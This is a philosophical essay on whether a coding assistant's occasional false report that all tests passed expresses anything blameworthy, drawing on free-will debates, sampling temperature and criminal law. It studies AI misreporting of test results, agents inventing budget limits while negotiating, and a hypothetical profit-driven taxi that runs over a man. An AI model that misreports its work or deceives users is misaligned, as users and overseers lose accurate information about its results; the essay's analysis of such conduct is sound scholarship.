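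2. The attitude leads to the act by counting in favour of it. The engineer's desire for a Friday release did not do this when her nerves jerked her hand. If the attitude is a missing concern, it must be true that the concern would have counted against the act.
3. The content of the attitude makes sense of the act. An intention to use a taser on someone makes no sense of shooting him, although it led Mehserle to reach for a weapon.

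The first condition is the most controversial. Sripada counts only cares, or rankings among cares. Arpaly and Schroeder's 2014 definition includes nothing about where a desire came from, so under it an implanted desire seems to count as the person's own. Rudy-Hiller counts even a judgment that the person picked up from her neighbours and never took to heart.

None of the three conditions requires the attitude to last for a minimum time. Rudy-Hiller says outright that a lack of regard on a single occasion is enough. For Sripada, a care includes a wish to go on caring, so a mood that passes in an afternoon would hardly qualify, but a care can be recent. In one of his examples, a graduate student named Raymond falls in love with a housemate within weeks of moving in, and his attentions to her already express how much he cares about her.

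On the whole self view, how much an attitude reflects on the person depends on its depth and fit. Newly formed attitudes usually lack these, so a brief one normally reflects on the person only slightly. Character theorists who follow Hume are the strictest and require a settled trait. Gardner, by contrast, thinks even a first cowardly act shows the person in a cowardly light. On Rudy-Hiller's view and the 2014 definition, the engineer's one lie in twenty years therefore expresses her willingness to deceive, but for a follower of Hume it expresses nothing she could be blamed for.

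## Does an AI system have anything an answer could express?

The engineer has attitudes that her false report could express, and philosophers disagree only about which of them count. It is less clear that the coding assistant has any attitudes for its false report to express. Altehenger and colleagues argue that some existing or near-future machines do have attitudes of the right kind, and that people can properly blame these machines for what they do.

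Some defenders of blaming machines mean blame in the attributability sense. They think it can be fitting to call a machine ruthless and disapprove of its conduct, although the machine deserves no punishment. Such blame can be useful because it lets people protest, show which norms they hold and start an argument about whether the conduct was wrong. But blaming a machine that wasn't to blame could serve the same purposes, so the usefulness of the blame does not make it accurate.

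### Two taxi drivers

Travis, a taxi driver, cares only about profit. He has learned that obeying traffic rules is usually profitable, and that breaking them can be more profitable when nobody is watching. One night, in a narrow lane, he sees a man lying in the road. He can't drive around the man, and stopping or turning back would take time. His passengers are deep in conversation and nobody else is there, so he runs the man over. Tesber is a self-driving taxi whose main goal is to maximise profit. It has learned the same things about traffic rules. It detects the man, registers that nobody is watching, infers that running him over is the most efficient course, and does so.

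Travis is blameworthy because he is indifferent to the man's life. If Tesber is just as indifferent, it seems to be blameworthy too. The natural objection is that a car is "indifferent" only in the way a rock is. Altehenger and colleagues answer, following Arpaly and Schroeder's 2014 book, that to care about something is to have an intrinsic desire for it. Tesber has no intrinsic desire to avoid killing people, and that lack is enough for blame if it explains what Tesber did.

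A rock lacks the desire too, so much depends on when a missing desire counts as explaining what happened. If aliens had given every creature on Earth eternal life, the crops would not have failed, but nobody would say that the crops failed because the aliens stayed away. The crops may well have failed because it didn't rain, since it could easily have rained. Similarly, Tesber's lack of the desire explains the killing only if Tesber could easily have had the desire. Altehenger and colleagues say it could, because a programmer might have put the desire there or Tesber might have learned it, and Tesber would then have stopped. A dog or a toddler couldn't easily have acquired such a sophisticated desire, so they think their account doesn't blame dogs or toddlers.

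Suppose two taxis run men over for the same reason, but the makers of one would have found it very hard to give it any concern for human life. Under that test, that taxi would be less to blame, or not to blame at all. The test seems to compare the makers more than the taxis.

Hakli and Mäkelä (2019) object that robots can't be responsible because other people gave them their characters. Altehenger and colleagues answer with the example of Travis, who might be ruthless because of a bad upbringing or because evil neuroscientists tampered with his brain. That history might make it unfair to punish him, but he would still be ruthless. Watson treated JoJo, the dictator's son, the same way. The reply works here because the blame in question doesn't involve punishment.

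### Four theories of desire

Altehenger and colleagues still have to show that a machine can have desires at all. They consider four theories of what a desire is.

On the functionalist theory, to desire profit is to be disposed to do whatever one believes will bring profit. Tesber has that disposition. A critic might say that Tesber has no real beliefs, because beliefs must play a part in producing speech. Altehenger and colleagues reply that this requirement would also deny beliefs to infants, most animals and people with severe aphasia. A chatbot would meet the requirement.

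On the teleofunctional theory, a desire is a state whose function is to cause behaviour that would satisfy it. Evolution and learning give animals' states their functions, and designers and training can do the same for a machine's states.

Arpaly and Schroeder hold the reward theory. When Louis is learning to dance with Ella, she steps forward with her left foot, he steps back with his right, and she smiles. The smile makes his brain more likely to release a learning signal, which strengthens the link between what he saw and what he did. According to the theory, having a learning system that responds this way to smiles *is* having an intrinsic desire that people smile at him. Many AI systems learn from rewards, and Altehenger and colleagues imagine that Tesber does, with profit in place of the smile.

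On the phenomenological theory, a desire is a disposition to have feelings, such as pleasure on coming to believe that one has got what one wanted. Altehenger and colleagues leave open whether an AI system could have desires in this sense, because nobody has settled which physical or functional properties feelings depend on. Carissa Véliz argues that algorithms cannot feel and therefore have neither desires nor a quality of will. Altehenger and colleagues reject her view but say little against it.

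### From the taxi to the assistant

The argument works well for Tesber partly because the story stipulates what Tesber wants. An observer of the coding assistant must infer what it wants, if anything, from 97 accurate reports and 3 false ones.

On the functionalist theory, the assistant seems to have something like a desire to report accurately, since it usually does so. Simply saying that Tesber lacks the good desire therefore doesn't explain its conduct. Altehenger and colleagues say in a footnote that they mean a lack of a *sufficiently strong* desire, which fits better. If the gap between the scores for "failure" and "success" had been much wider, the assistant would hardly ever have misreported the test, and the developers could perhaps have trained it that way. The weakness of the desire then explains why about 3 reports in 100 are false. It explains less well why *this* user got a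 false one, because the desire was just as weak in the 97 conversations with accurate reports.

Taken strictly, the reward theory implies that a deployed assistant has no intrinsic desires, because its weights are frozen and no learning signal reaches it. Tesber, by contrast, is still learning when it runs the man over. The assistant will write shorter answers after a user complains about long ones, but it does this because the complaint is now part of the text from which it computes its scores, not because a signal has strengthened some connection. There was a reward system during training, but much of it lay in separate software that graded the answers and adjusted the weights.

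A defender could argue that the assistant kept its desires when the company froze the weights, because it behaved the same way the next day. That reason relies on functionalism rather than the reward theory. It may also count against the reward theory, since a person whose brain stopped learning from rewards would presumably still want to eat.

Frozen weights are not a problem for the teleofunctional theory, because a state can keep its function after training ends, just as a can opener is still for opening cans after its factory closes. But training may not have given the assistant a desire for honesty. If the people who graded its answers liked good news, some of its states may have the function of pleasing users.

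Altehenger and colleagues have therefore shown that a machine could have desires in several respectable senses. Applying this to the assistant requires choosing a theory of desire. Of the three that don't involve feelings, Arpaly and Schroeder's is the least favourable to the assistant having desires.

### Keshet's argument

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that language models are not morally responsible for anything. Nearly all of them use a design called the transformer, and he states his argument about systems of that type:

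1. Moral responsibility requires "commitment-bearing agency".
2. Such agency requires intrinsic intentionality and the capacity for self-attributed action.
3. Such agency is the kind of free will that matters for responsibility.
4. Transformer-based systems lack intrinsic intentionality and self-attributed action, and so lack free will.
5. Therefore they are not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

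Keshet supports premise 1 by comparing a deliberate deceiver with someone who causes harm during an epileptic seizure. The deceiver has committed himself to a course of action that he can defend or take back. This is close to Angela Smith's view that responsible people must be able to answer for what they do. Premise 1 requires more than attributability does, so Altehenger and colleagues could accept it for other kinds of responsibility and still call Tesber ruthless. It may also require too much of people, since Bonnie, who took the cab from the parent in the rain, never committed herself to caring little about strangers.

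Premise 2 contains two technical terms, "intentionality" and "self-attributed action." Intentionality is the property of being about something. A thermometer that shows 22°C in a freezing room is broken, but it hasn't made a mistake, because its reading means something only to the people who use it. Someone who wrongly thinks there is a dog in the yard has made a mistake, because her thought means something to her. Keshet calls the thermometer's intentionality derived and the thinker's intrinsic. A self-attributed action is one that the agent takes as its own. For example, a woman who makes a promise can tell later whether she kept it, and can own up if she didn't.

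Premise 3 defines free will as acting for reasons, regarding one's actions as one's own, and controlling them. Keshet says that free will in this sense does not depend on indeterminism, so randomness could not provide it. This fits badly with his earlier definition, taken from Sartre's existentialism, under which a free agent determines its actions in a way that is not reducible to external causation. But he uses the version in premise 3, which many philosophers would accept.

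Keshet's argument depends mostly on premise 4, which he supports partly by describing how developers train models. He writes that a model learns to predict the next word of human text, always given the correct earlier words, and that sampling "is not used during training". He says the objective encodes regularities in how people use language, not truth. This fairly describes the earlier stages of training but leaves out the last, reinforcement learning, which now does much to turn a model into an assistant. In that stage the model samples its own answers, a grader scores them, and software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. The grader may be a program that predicts what people will like, or one that checks whether code runs or a sum is right.

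The status report shows how this can shape an assistant. Let p be the probability of an accurate report, and let the grader give a score of A to accurate reports and F to false ones. The average score is then pA + (1 − p)F. When the gap between the model's scores for "failure" and "success" widens a little, the average changes at the rate

p(1 − p)(A − F)

Suppose the grader's score is 1 for an accurate report (A) and 0 for a false one (F). If half the reports are accurate, the rate is 0.25. If 97 percent are accurate, it is 0.029. The pressure to improve is then almost nine times weaker, because the model seldom samples a false report for the grader to mark down. Training of this kind can easily leave a few false reports behind. If the grader can't detect false reports and prefers good news, F exceeds A, and training makes false reports more common.

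Keshet is wrong that sampling plays no part in training, and the training objective can depend on whether an answer is true. This removes one reason to accept premise 4 but doesn't refute it, because a grader can reward accurate reports whether or not they mean anything to the model.

Keshet also draws on philosophy. John Searle argued that manipulating symbols by formal rules is not enough for understanding. Stevan Harnad asked how symbols could have meaning for a system that connects them only with other symbols. Models that also process images and sound are the obvious counterexample, but Keshet cites evidence that they still rely heavily on text. He doesn't discuss programs that act on a computer. When the coding assistant runs the tests itself, the word "failed" in the log is connected with something that just happened, and the assistant's next actions can change the result. This weakens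 Harnad's point more than Searle's.

Keshet adds that a transformer has no unified perspective from which to endorse or disown its answers. He thinks the same is true of models that reason at length before answering, since they produce the reasoning in the same way as any other text. This last point would be a poor argument by itself, because a person's neurons produce her reasoning in the same way as her daydreams.

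In an appendix he answers functionalists, who hold that a mental state is whatever plays the right causal role, in brains or in computers. He argues that matching inputs and outputs doesn't show that a system's states mean anything *to the system*. But functionalists care about the causal roles of the states between input and output, so his argument works better against people who look only at behaviour.

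Compatibilism, the view that free will is compatible with determinism, leaves more room for an AI system's answer to express something. Keshet agrees that a free action can have causes, provided that the agent responds to reasons and can regard the action as its own. He says that transformers follow statistical correlations instead of evaluating reasons. Yet if someone changed the log to show every test passing, the assistant's report would almost certainly change too, which is at least a response to evidence. Keshet needs to argue that recognising something *as* a reason involves more than this, but his paper mostly asserts it.

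### Free will without responsibility

List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, sets a lower bar. Christian List, a philosopher in Munich, holds that a system has free will if and only if it meets three conditions:

- **Intentional agency:** it pursues goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- **Alternative possibilities:** it could take more than one course of action.
- **Causal control:** its beliefs, desires and similar states make the difference to what it does.

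Someone who commits a premeditated crime normally meets all three conditions, and a sleepwalker doesn't. To find out whether a machine meets them, List asks whether we explain its behaviour better by treating it as an agent that makes choices. He counts a good explanation of this kind as evidence of agency, as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive. A chess computer fails this test, because we can explain its behaviour just as well by a rule that assigns a move to every position.

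Critics say language models have no stable beliefs, since they give different users inconsistent answers. List cites Levinstein and Herrmann, who think a model might form accurate beliefs because these would help it predict text. He also cites Gurnee and Tegmark, who found units inside language models that track locations and dates. He concludes that whether a model has beliefs is largely an empirical question.

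The condition of alternative possibilities looks harder for a computer to meet, because its circuits are deterministic. List answers that possibility depends on the level of description. Only one thing can happen next given the exact state of every circuit, but several things may still be possible given only what the system has read and what it is trying to do. The 100 conversations about the failed test were identical at this coarser level, yet the system gave two different reports. List doesn't think free will requires unpredictability, however. His friends can always predict that he won't order alcohol, because he dislikes it, but he still chooses his drink.

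Causal control has two requirements, which List meets when he raises his arm to vote "yes" in a committee. He would not have raised it without intending to vote "yes", and he would have raised it in similar circumstances if he had that intention.

List doesn't claim that current systems meet these conditions, and he thinks free will would not be enough for moral responsibility. Great apes probably have free will in his sense, but we don't hold them morally responsible, because they largely lack the capacity for moral thought. A language model, by contrast, can discuss right and wrong at length, but it is much harder to be sure that it wants anything than it is with an ape.

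### Would a volitionist blame the assistant?

Volitionists would ask whether the assistant controlled what it did and was aware of what it was doing. Strict volitionists would also ask whether it was aware that this was wrong.

The assistant has some control over its reports, since they depend on the log. By List's test, blame for one false report also requires that some state of the assistant was present in that conversation and absent from the 97 that ended in accurate reports. If the report depends on a single word, there was no such state, because the model computed the same scores every time. If the assistant reasons in writing first, there may have been one. For example, it might have written in one conversation that a clean result would let the release go ahead on Friday, and that sentence could have led it to report a clean result.

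There is better evidence of control over longer tasks. *The Phantom Agent*, by Gervais and Nay, describes an experiment in which an AI agent had to set up a server with a login system despite missing software, blocked files and other faults. In fifty trials it almost never just repeated a failed command. It tried other approaches, sometimes in a different programming language, and it never swapped the task for an easier one. This shows that the agent could steer towards a goal, though the researchers set that goal. The AI system Claude Code designed, ran and provisionally evaluated the experiment with little human steering, so it would be good to see other people repeat it.

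Volitionists also trace blame to earlier choices. An assistant that decided early in a long task not to read the log would resemble the doctor who chose not to read the journal supplement. But an instance's history begins with the conversation, and the instance did not choose the training that came before it. Volitionists looking further back for a knowing wrong therefore soon reach the developers.

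Awareness of the act is easier to test. Abbott and Sarch (2019), in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, propose a dispositional test, on which an AI knows a fact if it would affirm the fact when asked, revise its plans on learning that it was false, and otherwise behave as though it were practically certain. Someone could restore the conversation to just before the false report, so that the report can't influence what the assistant does next, and ask it to repair the software. If it goes straight to the failing test, it knows in this sense that the test failed.

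In a further experiment by Gervais and Nay, two AI agents negotiated software licences in 100 sessions. The agents invented budget limits that their instructions did not contain. This is hard to explain as misreading. But they may have been imitating how people bargain, without representing the other side as deceived, and the test above could help to show whether they were.

An assistant will usually agree that it is wrong to tell a user that every test passed when one failed. Haji thinks that Tara may be to blame for drinking even though she isn't thinking about the wrongness of getting drunk, and might likewise count the assistant as aware of the wrong, if it has beliefs at all. A strict volitionist requires the assistant to have been thinking that the false report was wrong when it made it. The nearest thing would be the assistant writing in its reasoning that the report would mislead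 the user. Even that would be imperfect evidence, because written reasoning can omit what actually led to the answer. Keshet would add that the sentence means nothing to the assistant. A strict volitionist should therefore excuse the assistant for nearly all its false reports, though she also excuses people for many of theirs.

### What a criminal court would need

Criminal lawyers have had to think about these questions for practical reasons. In 2015 Swiss police seized Random Darknet Shopper, a program that artists had given $100 in bitcoin each week to spend in an online market. It had bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport. The authorities had people they could charge but chose not to. Abbott and Sarch are more interested in "Hard AI Crimes", where a program does something that would be a crime if a person did it and no identifiable human being is culpable.

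The requirement of a voluntary act is an early obstacle to finding an AI system guilty of a crime. Abbott and Sarch quote the legal philosopher Gideon Yaffe, who reads the requirement to mean that "only bodily movements guided by conscious mental representations count". A legislature could drop the requirement for AI systems. It could also give them a duty to avoid certain harms, which would make them guilty by omission if they failed.

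A court would also need to find a guilty mind. Abbott and Sarch offer three ways to meet or remove this requirement. First, courts could attribute a developer's or user's state of mind to the program, as they attribute an employee's to a company, but in hard cases nobody has a culpable state of mind to attribute. Second, legislatures could create offences that require no guilty mind. Many lawyers think such offences are unjust to people. It is less clear that they would be unjust to a program, but they might weaken the meaning of a conviction. Third, courts could decide directly what the program intended and knew.

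This last approach adapts the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of intention. A driver who intends to hit a pedestrian watches for changes and adjusts his driving to make a collision more likely, while a driver who merely foresees a collision does not. A court could ask whether a self-driving car made such adjustments. In the status report case, it could ask whether the assistant did anything to keep the user believing the false report, such as editing the log. A single false sentence, without such behavior before or after it, would be weak evidence of intent.

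For Abbott and Sarch, culpability would be insufficient regard for the interests the law protects, as in Sarch's manifestation account. A program would show insufficient regard if it could take account of people's interests but acted in a way inconsistent with giving them proper weight. They say that this is legal culpability, not moral blame. But Sarch's account requires a real failure in the offender's motivation, so applying it to a machine reopens the dispute over whether the machine has any motivation. A court could settle the matter by legal fiction, as courts do for companies, but that would be no reason to think that the answer expressed anything.

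Abbott and Sarch conclude that the theoretical case for punishing AI is coherent but that punishing it would not be justified. They argue that it would require radical changes to the law, while modest changes to the criminal law for people, perhaps with wider civil liability, would achieve much the same.

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, leave out the machine's state of mind. They want courts to presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does, or to hold the people who build and use it to an objective standard such as reasonable care. They argue that courts look into a person's actual state of mind mainly to protect liberty, which a program does not have. In Counterman v. Colorado, for example, the Supreme Court required prosecutors to prove that a man charged with making online threats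 understood how threatening they were, so that other people would not censor themselves.

Ayres and Balkin develop this approach for defamation and copyright. If a chatbot is asked to list a man's crimes and invents some, they compare the developer to the maker of a defective product rather than a reckless journalist. By this standard, the most important fact about the coding assistant is that 3 percent of its reports are false. The approach fits criminal law less well, because carelessness could make developers guilty of crimes that other people commit only on purpose.

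Gervais and Nay agree that responsibility should stay with people, but they think courts can sometimes treat an AI system's conduct as intentional. They argue that the law uses intent to decide who bears the consequences. Courts already attribute intent to companies, which have no minds, so Searle's distinction between original and derived intentionality matters little in law. They would have courts consider how autonomously a system acts, whether it persists towards a goal, whether its design invites people to rely on it, how opaque it is, and where its owner has deployed it. The same conduct might count as intentional in a civil suit but not in a prosecution, because criminal punishment makes sense only for something that people can meaningfully blame.

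For criminal cases, Gervais and Nay therefore look to the human decision to release the system. Under the Model Penal Code, a person is reckless if she consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk. An executive might meet that standard if she knew that the assistant misreported 3 failed tests in 100 and still let it approve software for hospital equipment. If she had refused to have it tested to avoid finding out, a court could treat her as if she had known. If her staff had run it 100 times and happened to see no false report, she might honestly not have known, and the prosecution would have to show in some other way that she was aware of the risk.

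## Can an answer drawn at random be the system's own?

Suppose the coding assistant does have something like a desire to report accurately, and a weaker desire to give users good news. The report the user receives still depends partly on a random number. Philosophers had a similar worry about people long before language models existed. If nothing about a person settles which of two things she will do, it is hard to see how what she does can be up to her.

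### Alice and the thousand replays

Peter van Inwagen turned this worry into a thought experiment in his 2000 paper *Free Will Remains a Mystery*, and *Van Inwagen's Libertarianism* (2012) quotes the main passage. Alice can lie or tell the truth. She seriously considers both and tells the truth, but the past and the laws of nature did not guarantee that she would. God then returns the universe to exactly how it was just before she chose and lets it run again, a thousand times over. She lies in some replays and tells the truth in others. Van Inwagen thinks the share of lies will almost certainly settle at some value, perhaps 30 percent. In the simplest case it settles near half. After 100 replays Alice has told the truth 53 times and lied 48 times (he seems to be counting her original choice too), and after a thousand she has told the truth 493 times and lied 508 times.

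Van Inwagen says that anyone who had watched 726 replays would feel sure that the 727th was a matter of chance. But Alice's original choice was just like the 727th, so it was a matter of chance too, and he doesn't see how she could have determined it. He still believes that people have free will, but he also thinks determinism would rule it out, so he calls free will a mystery.

*A New Role for Rollbacks* divides van Inwagen's argument into two steps. The replays are meant to show that Alice's choice had an objective probability, and he then infers that a choice with an objective probability isn't free. The paper points out that he gives little support for this inference. "Chance" may just mean that nothing determined the choice, and showing that Alice therefore didn't control it would take a further argument.

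Lara Buchak, in *Free Acts and Chance*, challenges the probability step in van Inwagen's argument. Van Inwagen expects the share of replays in which Alice lies to settle because of the law of large numbers, which explains why a long run of coin tosses comes out close to the coin's bias. But that law applies only if each trial has the same definite probability, which is what the replays were supposed to show. Buchak describes a series that never settles. Alice lies in the first replay, tells the truth in the next 9, lies in the next 90, tells the truth in the next 900, and so on, so the share of lies keeps swinging between roughly 1/11 and 10/11. Nothing in van Inwagen's story makes this series unlikely, and Buchak thinks nobody could test, even in principle, whether the share would settle.

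Schlosser, in *Reasons, causes, and chance-incompatibilism*, accepts her objection but thinks it does little to help libertarians. (Libertarians here believe that we have free will and that it requires some of our choices to be undetermined.) If Alice is rational and sees much stronger reasons for honesty than for lying, those reasons should make her more likely to be honest. So her choice has some probability beforehand, even if only a rough one. Schlosser grants that Alice has some control, since her reasons influence what she does, but she seems to lack control over whether she tells the truth *rather than* lies. This is a better basis for van Inwagen's worry than the replays, because it relies only on the idea that reasons differ in strength.

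### Replaying the assistant

Nobody can replay Alice's choice, but anyone who can restore a model's conversation can replay its answer. The 100 status reports are replays of this kind. Buchak's objection doesn't apply to them, because the software draws each report independently from the same probability distribution. In a million reports, the chance that the share of false ones would fall outside the range of 2.9 to 3.1 percent is less than one in a million.

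God's replay restores everything, whereas a tester's usually restores the conversation but not the random seed. The assistant's 3 percent is therefore a probability given only the conversation and the model.

A libertarian might still hope that something in the assistant makes the choice, over and above its scores. *A New Role for Rollbacks* reconstructs Derk Pereboom's argument against a similar idea about people. Some libertarians think that a person is a cause in her own right, beyond the events in her brain. If Alice were such a cause and could freely go either way in every replay, there would be no reason to expect her record to match a probability fixed in advance, and a close match would be an incredible coincidence. The assistant's record does match, because the software picks words by comparing a random number with the probabilities, which leaves nothing for an extra chooser to do.

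In *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery*, Shabo defends van Inwagen by imagining a device that uses a quantum process to light either a red lamp or a white one, with equal probability, when Clara turns its key. It may be up to Clara whether a lamp lights, but not which one. A libertarian will object that human choices do not come from known randomizing devices, so Shabo has scientists hide a smaller device in Clara's head. When it works, it scrambles the signals in her deliberation so that she is equally likely to turn the key or leave it. It works only half the time, and by coincidence her own deliberation would also give even odds. Shabo asks what makes her unscrambled choice up to her, since she would turn the key in some replays of the same situation and not in others, with nothing different beforehand.

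The libertarian's reply does not work for the assistant, because its makers can point to the line of code that does the drawing. Even so, the sampler differs from the device in Clara's head, which operates independently of the odds her own deliberation would have produced. The sampler draws according to the odds that the model computed from the log and the user's question. If it wrote "failure" and "success" equally often whatever the log contained, we could learn nothing about the model from the reports. Because it follows the model's odds, we can learn a good deal, but only from many reports.

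### Why this report and not the other?

People who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else. List takes this point from Miller's work on how people explain things and uses it to argue that good explanations of an AI system should be contrastive. The explanation then depends on which alternative the behavior is contrasted with.

The model's scores explain how a user could receive a false report. Training and the conversation together gave "success" a score only 3.48 below that of "failure", so "success" had a real chance of being drawn. The scores also explain why the user got a false report rather than unrelated text, and why false reports are as common as they are.

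But the user may want to know why she got a false report when her colleague, who had the same conversation, got an accurate one. The scores don't explain this, because they were the same for both. Only the random number was different, and nothing else explains why the reports differed, at least when the whole report depends on one word.

This limits what the false report can express, but it may still express something. On the accounts of expression discussed earlier, an act expresses an attitude only if the attitude led to the act by counting in favour of it. If the assistant has a desire to give good news, and that desire raised the score of "success", then it counted in favour of the false report and the report can express it. The report can't express a preference for good news over accuracy, since the scores favoured accuracy by more than 32 to 1. The desire counted for no more in her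 conversation than in her colleague's, so the two reports are equally good grounds for thinking badly of the assistant, although she has more to complain about because she was misled.

Some people will find this hard to accept, because we usually treat liars and honest people differently. But when the engineer lies, we assume that something was different that Thursday. Perhaps she was more worried about the deadline or thought less about her manager. If her mind had been exactly the same on 97 other Thursdays when she told the truth, it would be much less clear what the lie added.

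### A commitment that is kept 97 percent of the time

Cogley (2015), in *Rolling Back the Luck Problem for Libertarianism*, thinks replays can show how much control a person has. He imagines three people on their way to an important meeting who each see someone being attacked and stop to help. When God replays the scene, Anne helps about half the time. She sees about equal reason to help and to go to the meeting, so we should expect this of her. Jan firmly believes that she ought to help and has resolved to do so, but she also helps only about half the time and would be horrified to learn this. Stan has the same belief and resolution as Jan, and he helps in 978 of 1,000 replays.

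Cogley says that a person's control depends on how well the frequency with which she takes an option matches the strength of her commitment to it. Anne and Stan therefore have much more control than Jan. Stan deserves the most praise, because his record shows both a strong concern for victims and the ability to act on it. Anne deserves less because she is only moderately in favour of helping.

This answers part of van Inwagen's worry, since a settled share of replays, whether 50 percent or 97.8 percent, doesn't by itself show that a choice was out of someone's control. But Cogley admits that Anne can't select which option she takes in the actual case, and he says little about the 22 replays in which Stan hurries on. By hypothesis, Stan's concern for victims was just as strong in those replays as in the other 978, so weaker concern can't explain why he hurried on.

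The assistant's record closely resembles Stan's. To apply Cogley's test, we would also need evidence of its commitment from outside that record. Someone could ask the assistant what an honest report should say when a test fails. If it almost always says the report should mention the failure, its conduct fits its stated standard quite well, though not perfectly. But the company running the assistant can change the record without changing the standard.

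### Turning the temperature up and down

The softmax divides every score by the temperature, so the gap of 3.48 between the scores for "failure" and "success" becomes 6.96 at a temperature of 0.5 and 1.74 at a temperature of 2. Halving the temperature therefore squares the odds of an accurate report, and doubling it reduces them to their square root.

| Temperature | Gap after dividing | Odds of an accurate report | Share of false reports |
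|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.96 | about 1,050 to 1 | about 0.1 percent |
| 1 | 3.48 | about 32.5 to 1 | about 3 percent |
| 2 | 1.74 | about 5.7 to 1 | about 15 percent |

All three rows use the same weights and the same conversation. At a temperature of 0.5, a tester who collected 100 reports would probably see no false ones. At 2, she would see about 15, and by Cogley's test the assistant would look less like Stan and more like Jan.

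Whether changing the sampling temperature can make an assistant less honest depends on whether "the assistant" means the weights or the whole running system. Users deal with the running system, which includes the temperature as much as the weights. If it misleads five times as many people after the change, it would be strange to call it just as honest as before. It would also be strange to say that the operator weakened the assistant's commitment to honesty by changing one number in the sampling software. The weights' contribution is found in the gap between the scores, which changing the temperature does not affect. A statement such as "It gives a false report 3 percent of the time" is incomplete unless it specifies the temperature.

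The operator is the obvious person to answer for the rise from 3 percent to 15, since only the temperature changed. But the model also matters, because the effect of raising the temperature depends on how unlikely the model had made the false report. If the gap had been 10, a temperature of 2 would have produced a false report less than once in 100 times.

Varying the temperature therefore gives a range of cases between the sampler and Clara's device. As the temperature rises, the gap between the two words shrinks towards zero and they become almost equally likely, whatever the log contains, so the reports depend less and less on the model. As the temperature falls towards zero, the reports approach greedy decoding, which picks the model's most probable word and doesn't show how close the second word was.

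### Every exact answer is a fluke

So far the report has depended on one word. Suppose instead that it is 60 words long, and that the model gave each word it used a probability of 0.8. The probability of the whole text is then 0.8^60, or about one in 650,000. The user will almost certainly never see that text again, even if it is accurate and typical.

A company can't excuse its assistant's false report by saying that the chance of those exact words was tiny, because the same is true of every accurate report. What matters is how often the assistant gives that kind of answer, and to measure this someone has to decide which answers count as the same kind.

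The 3 percent is such a total, since it adds up the probabilities of every wording of the false claim. Wagner and Abend (2026) call these totals semantic probability in *Express Your Doubts*, and note that they are hard to extend beyond simple cases. If a model predicts a coin toss, it's unclear which total should include "probably heads", and a longer answer may describe many events at once.

Status reports raise the same difficulty. An answer such as "Everything looks good apart from one small thing" is neither a clear report nor a clear denial of the failure. The choice of description also affects how isolated the false reports look. Suppose 40 of the 97 accurate reports mention the failure but call it minor, without any basis in the log. Then the assistant denied the failure in 3 answers out of 100, but denied it or played it down in 43. The user who received a false report got a rare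 answer if only denials count, but an extreme example of something the assistant does nearly half the time if playing down the failure counts too.

Both counts are correct, but they answer different questions. The narrow count is better for deciding whether to trust a statement that the tests passed. The broad count may be more useful for asking what an answer expresses, because a wish to reassure the user would explain all 43 answers. Someone could also choose the description to suit the verdict. "Wrote something about a test" covers all 100 answers and so doesn't distinguish between them, while "used exactly these words" makes every answer an exception. Settling the description before counting reduces this risk.

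### What the spread is made of

Even with the kinds of answer settled, the 3 percent could have several sources.

One possible source of the false reports is a habit of wording. People who write about software tests often write that all of them passed, so a model may have learned the sentence as a stock phrase. Wagner and Abend describe how text misrepresents the world in this way. Language models tend to call bananas green, presumably because people seldom mention that a banana is yellow. Other researchers found that models asked about a coin lean towards "heads" even when the prompt says the coin is fair. If the false reports came from a habit like this, they would resemble the slip of the engineer who types her usual Thursday sentence.

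Another source is doubt about the facts. The log might be ambiguous, and the model might give some weight to the possibility that the test didn't really fail. A false report would then be more like the honest colleague's misreading than like a lie. It would be an odd misreading, though, because sampling can turn a small doubt into a flat assertion, which people rarely do. A person who is 97 percent sure that a test failed doesn't announce 3 times in 100 that it passed. She says that it failed, perhaps with a caution. Wagner and Abend make a similar point about prediction. If a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, someone who always guesses heads will be right 60 percent of the time, but someone who guesses heads only 60 percent of the time will be right just 52 percent of the time.

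The third source is competing motives, if the assistant has any. Training may have encouraged both accuracy and pleasing the user, and the assistant may give false reports when the motive to please is stronger. Of the three sources, only this one would give the user something like a reason for resentment. The spread might also come from a mixture of personas, which raises the question of character.

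Changing the conversation could help show whether the false reports come from doubt, habit or a pull towards pleasing the user. If a clearer log makes them disappear, doubt was probably the cause. If they disappear when the user asks "How many tests failed?", which doesn't invite the stock phrase, habit is a better explanation. If they become more common when she mentions that the release depends on a clean run, that suggests a pull towards pleasing her. Wagner and Abend recommend asking a model to state probabilities in its answer instead of reading them off its word scores. If the assistant says it is 99.9 percent certain that a test failed, doubt is a poor explanation for denying it 3 times in 100. The stated figure is also an output of the model, so it is only some evidence of how certain the assistant is.

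### When a random draw becomes a reason

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so two reports can differ in their reasoning as well as in their answers. McCall and Lowe (2005), in *Indeterminist Free Will*, think that van Inwagen was wrong to locate all the indeterminism in a single event at the end, when Alice chooses. They describe Jane, who is deciding between a holiday in Hawaii and one in Colorado. She prefers surfing to rafting and is about to choose Hawaii when she sees a spectacular photograph of the Grand Canyon and begins to lean towards Colorado. She then discovers that renting a beach house would cost less than two weeks of trail-riding, and she buys a ticket to Honolulu.

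If God replayed Jane's deliberation a thousand times, she might choose Hawaii 452 times and Colorado 548 times. McCall and Lowe deny that any of these decisions would be due to chance. They say the indeterminism is spread over the whole deliberation, in the weight Jane gives each consideration, and that she could justify every step to a friend. They hold that what happens for a reason does not happen by chance.

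That last claim needs more support. Jane's reasons explain why she went to Hawaii, but they don't obviously explain why she went there instead of Colorado, since in 548 replays she started from the same point and chose Colorado. Van Inwagen could instead replay the moment when she decides how much the beach house matters. McCall and Lowe reply in effect that her judgment controls the weighting, but he doubts she has that control. Their account works better as a description of what deliberation adds. By the end, Jane has a reason for her choice that she lacked at the beginning and doesn't gain in every replay.

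A model that reasons in writing can resemble her. Suppose that in 5 percent of conversations the assistant writes, early in its reasoning, that the failed test is probably "flaky", meaning that it sometimes fails for no good reason. In half of those conversations, it then tells the user that every test passed. In the rest, where it doesn't write that sentence, it makes this false report only once in 200 times. The overall rate of false reports is still about 3 percent, but about five out of six of them now follow the sentence about flakiness. If a user asks why she got a false report and her colleague didn't, the answer can include what her instance wrote, that the failure was probably not real, as well as the random number.

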